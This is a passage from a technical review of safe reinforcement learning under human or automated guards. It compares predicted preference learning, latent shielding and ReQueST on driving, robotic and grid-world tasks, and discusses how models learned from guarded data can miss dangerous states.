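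At each step under human control, the program also predicts where the learner's own proposal would lead over the next L steps. It stores a preference for the human's action a_h over the learner's action a_n in the current state and in each of the L predicted states. With L = 4, a takeover of ten steps produces 50 preferences. For each one, training reduces

−log σ(β · [log π(a_h | s) − log π(a_n | s)])

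where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The loss falls as the policy makes the human's action more probable relative to the learner's. A second loss trains the policy to copy the human in the states where the human really drove. PPL has no value function. The preferences tell the learner which of two actions is better, but not how bad the worse one is.

Cai and colleagues prove a bound that describes the trade-off between too short and too long a forecast, but it is too loose to use for choosing L. For example, suppose β = 0.1, the mismatch between the copied labels and ideal ones is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learner fits the labels as well as the human's own policy would. The bound then already exceeds the largest possible shortfall.

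Cai and colleagues therefore chose L by experiment. In MetaDrive, success rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. They used L = 4 for driving and for a simulated arm that wipes a table, and L = 6 for an arm that places a metal ring over a peg. Four driving steps last 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels less than six metres.

The table compares PPL with PVP in tests without a guard. During training, the guard was a person in the first row and a trained policy in the others.

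| Task | PPL success | PVP success | Training steps, PPL and PVP | Steps under the guard's control, PPL and PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, human guard | 0.76 | 0.46 | 10,000 and 10,000 | 2,900 and 4,900 |
| Driving | 0.80 | 0.56 | 6,000 and 10,000 | 1,200 and 2,500 |
| Table wiping | 0.80 | 0.58 | 2,000 and 4,000 | 200 and 2,300 |
| Placing the ring | 0.51 | 0.35 | 200,000 and 200,000 | 48,000 and 49,000 |

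These results show that PPL learns faster than PVP, but not that it ends up better, since PVP reached a success rate of 0.857 in MetaDrive after 40,000 steps in its original study. The published tables give success, return and distance covered but not crashes, which would measure more directly whether the predicted states made the learner safer.

In further tests with the trained guard, the full method succeeded in 81 per cent of test drives after 10,000 steps. Without the preferences it succeeded in 42 per cent, and with the preferences alone in 4 per cent. When the learner copied the human's action in the predicted states, it succeeded in 36 per cent, slightly less than with no predicted states at all. The human's action may often be wrong for the predicted state but still better than what the learner proposed, which would explain why preferring it helps and copying it does not. For example,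 steering back fully may be too much on wet grass, but it is probably better than driving on into the ditch.

### How good the forecast has to be

PPL made its predictions by running the MetaDrive simulator forward, so they were exact about the car's physics. This isn't possible on a real road. Cai and colleagues also tried replacing the simulator with a simple formula that treats the car as a bicycle and assumes all other traffic stands still. Success fell only from 81 to 78 per cent.

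They then added random errors to the predicted states. PPL still did better than the other methods with errors of up to a quarter of the state's size in driving and table wiping, and up to an eighth in placing the ring.

Random errors point in different directions, so they partly cancel out over many preferences, but consistent errors don't. For example, the bicycle formula leaves out skidding, so on a wet road it would predict the wrong position for the car every time. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulations without wet roads.

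### Learning a model that contains the danger

A person has to write the bicycle formula, but in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) had the learner build its own model from experience and use it as a guard. They call this latent shielding, because the model predicts compressed, or latent, descriptions of future states instead of full images. A separate network labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe.

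Before the learner acts, the shield uses a model of the environment to simulate several futures of the proposed action. In a simple grid world, it simulates 20 futures of two steps each and, with a threshold of 15 per cent, blocks the action if at least four contain a violation. It then looks for another action whose simulated future is safe. If it finds none, the learner acts at random. The learner also trains inside the model, which reduces the number of violations in the real environment.

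A shield that relies on an untrained model can block safe actions. If the model labels every state as unsafe, the learner can't explore, and the model never improves. To avoid this, He et al. started training with the shield off and introduced it in stages.

The experiments compared latent shielding with an unguarded learner and with a shield that looks ahead by running the simulator's own program. Both shields stayed on during the tests.

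| Grid world | Guard | Violations in training | Violations per test episode | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed map | None | 2,306 | 2.25 | 13,148 |
| One fixed map | Latent shield | 1,262 | 0.30 | 15,067 |
| One fixed map | Simulator-based shield | 0 | 0 | 12,468 |
| Changing maps | None | 15,309 | 33.7 | 6,825 |
| Changing maps | Latent shield | 14,018 | 4.50 | 8,084 |
| Changing maps | Simulator-based shield | 0 | 0 | 1,938 |

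The latent shield cut test violations to about a seventh on both kinds of map. But on the changing maps, the shielded learner committed almost as many violations in training as the unguarded one. He and colleagues call these visits to unsafe states a necessary sacrifice, unless the model can learn about danger beforehand. Latent shielding by itself is therefore unsuitable for a car that has to learn on the road.

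### Asking people about accidents that never happened

A person doesn't have to see a real crash to know that it is bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used this in a method called ReQueST. It starts with a model of how the environment responds to actions. A program then searches the model for behaviour of four kinds to show to a person:

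- behaviour on which several reward networks disagree most
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, in case the networks wrongly rate something as good
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which brings up dangerous states
- behaviour least like anything the person has already labelled

The person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the networks learn rewards from these labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The learner acts in the real environment only after this, using the model and the learned rewards to plan.

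One test was a navigation task with a goal and a trap. The learner started in the corner far from the trap in training, but close to it in the test. Learners that could get feedback only on states they had visited never learned about the trap, and failed in 75 per cent of tests. ReQueST's networks recognised every unsafe state, and its learner never entered the trap.

This is the coverage gap in its simplest form, and labels for imagined states closed it completely. But Reddy and colleagues made the task easy by having a program play the person and by writing the rule of motion into the model by hand. The method could also request labels for any point on the map, including points the learner couldn't have reached in one step.

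In a car-racing game, where the model had to be learned, such free invention produced images that made no sense, so the researchers asked only about behaviour that was possible according to the model. Questions about low-reward behaviour were the most useful in that game, because unsafe states were otherwise rare. However, the model had been trained on random driving, with no guard to keep the car on the track.

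Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people. The learner had to collect three apples on a platform in a three-dimensional simulation without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first spent a total of 160 hours exploring the platform, with instructions to cover it thoroughly and stay safe. A network learned to predict future images from recordings of this exploration. In two rounds of judging, which took another ten hours, people watched clips generated by the network and drew a curve showing the reward at each moment, with negative rewards near the edge.

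The trained learner collected two apples on average. A conventional learner with a penalty for falling collected all three, but it fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by the contractors' mistakes.

Those mistakes could have taught the model what a fall looks like. Rahtz and colleagues therefore removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new model and collected new human judgements. The learner's safety in the test did not change significantly, either in this task or in a second one where it had to keep away from certain blocks.

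### When the model has the same gap

The central objection to these methods is that a model learned from guarded data may be wrong about the states the guard kept the system from reaching. A shield trained without examples of a car on the verge may predict that the car drives on, and a person shown a clip of that prediction would have no reason to mark it as unsafe. Suwandi's bound applies directly to such models, but it guarantees little for a policy that often visits states that the training data hardly cover.

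He and colleagues offer a little evidence for the objection. They gave three trained models the same starting image and the same ten actions, then compared the predicted futures. The model from the learner that had always had a simulator-based shield did worse than the latent-shielding model. They suggest this may be because that learner had never entered an unsafe state, so its model had trouble representing one. But the latent-shielding model had also received extra training in recognising violations, which could explain the difference. They also judged the predictions by eye.

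The experiment by Rahtz and colleagues is stronger evidence for the opposing argument, that a learner can do without values for places it never enters. Their learner stayed safe without any recorded falls to learn from. It needed a good model of the platform up to the edge, and people supplied the knowledge that the edge was dangerous, which they could do without seeing what happened beyond it.

Two features of the experiment limit how far the result carries over to guarded driving. First, the contractors had explored the platform thoroughly, whereas a driver who always turns the car back a metre early produces no recordings of that last metre. Second, a fall ended the episode, so the test measured whether the learner avoided the edge but not whether it could recover.

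Rahtz and colleagues also point out that in some tasks, a person can't mark states as getting closer to danger. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. They suggest training the model on accidents that do little damage, such as dropping plastic cups, in the hope that it generalises to more harmful ones.

Staging failures is one way to get data from beyond the guard's boundary. For a car, engineers could wet a closed track and record recoveries from a skid. This gives real measurements, but only of the accidents someone thought to stage. Reddy and colleagues suggest also using recordings of past failures. They note that a model can serve many later tasks, so any dangerous experience it needed doesn't have to be collected again for each one.

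A separate simulator doesn't depend on the guard's data and can simulate as many crashes as needed. PPL and the simulator-based shield both had perfect simulators, so their results are a best case. Expert knowledge can fill part of the gap with less effort, as the bicycle formula did. But a simulator or a formula can omit the same things the engineers overlooked when they set the guard's boundary, such as a wet road. A staged skid could reveal that omission, so it makes sense to use staged failures to check a simulator as well as to train the learner.

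### Keeping the guard on

The simple alternative is to leave the guard in place after training. The learner then never has to act alone, so the missing values matter much less, as was the case for the Snake learners when they played with the strict shield on.

This can reduce the learner's reward, as the grid-world table shows. The simulator-based shield prevented every violation, but its learner earned 5 per cent less reward than the unguarded one on the fixed map and 72 per cent less on the changing maps. In a second task, where a car had to stop as close as possible to a cliff, the shielded learner earned only 2 per cent less when the controls stuck one time in ten.

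When the controls stuck half the time, the shield no longer prevented every fall. The car went over the cliff 0.22 times per episode with the shield and 0.54 times without it. He and colleagues note that a shield of this kind looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can let a learner enter a state where a violation is unavoidable. Such a shield also needs the simulator to run for as long as the learner is in use. In the cliff task, it checked 1,024 possible futures at every step, while the latent shield checked no more than 20.

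A human guard needs no simulator but takes far more time. Cai and colleagues describe constant monitoring during training as a heavy mental load that limits how widely people can use such methods, and training lasted 12 minutes in their main experiment. Supervising a thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would take 10,000 hours daily, about as much work as driving them.

The benefit of a permanent guard also depends on whether it fails at different times from the learner. If a learner needs rescuing once in 100 hours and the guard misses one rescue in 1,000 at random, an accident happens about once in 100,000 hours. But if both learned from the same guarded data, the guard is most likely to miss the situations the learner handles badly. If it misses one rescue in 10 for that reason, the accident rate rises to one in 1,000 hours.
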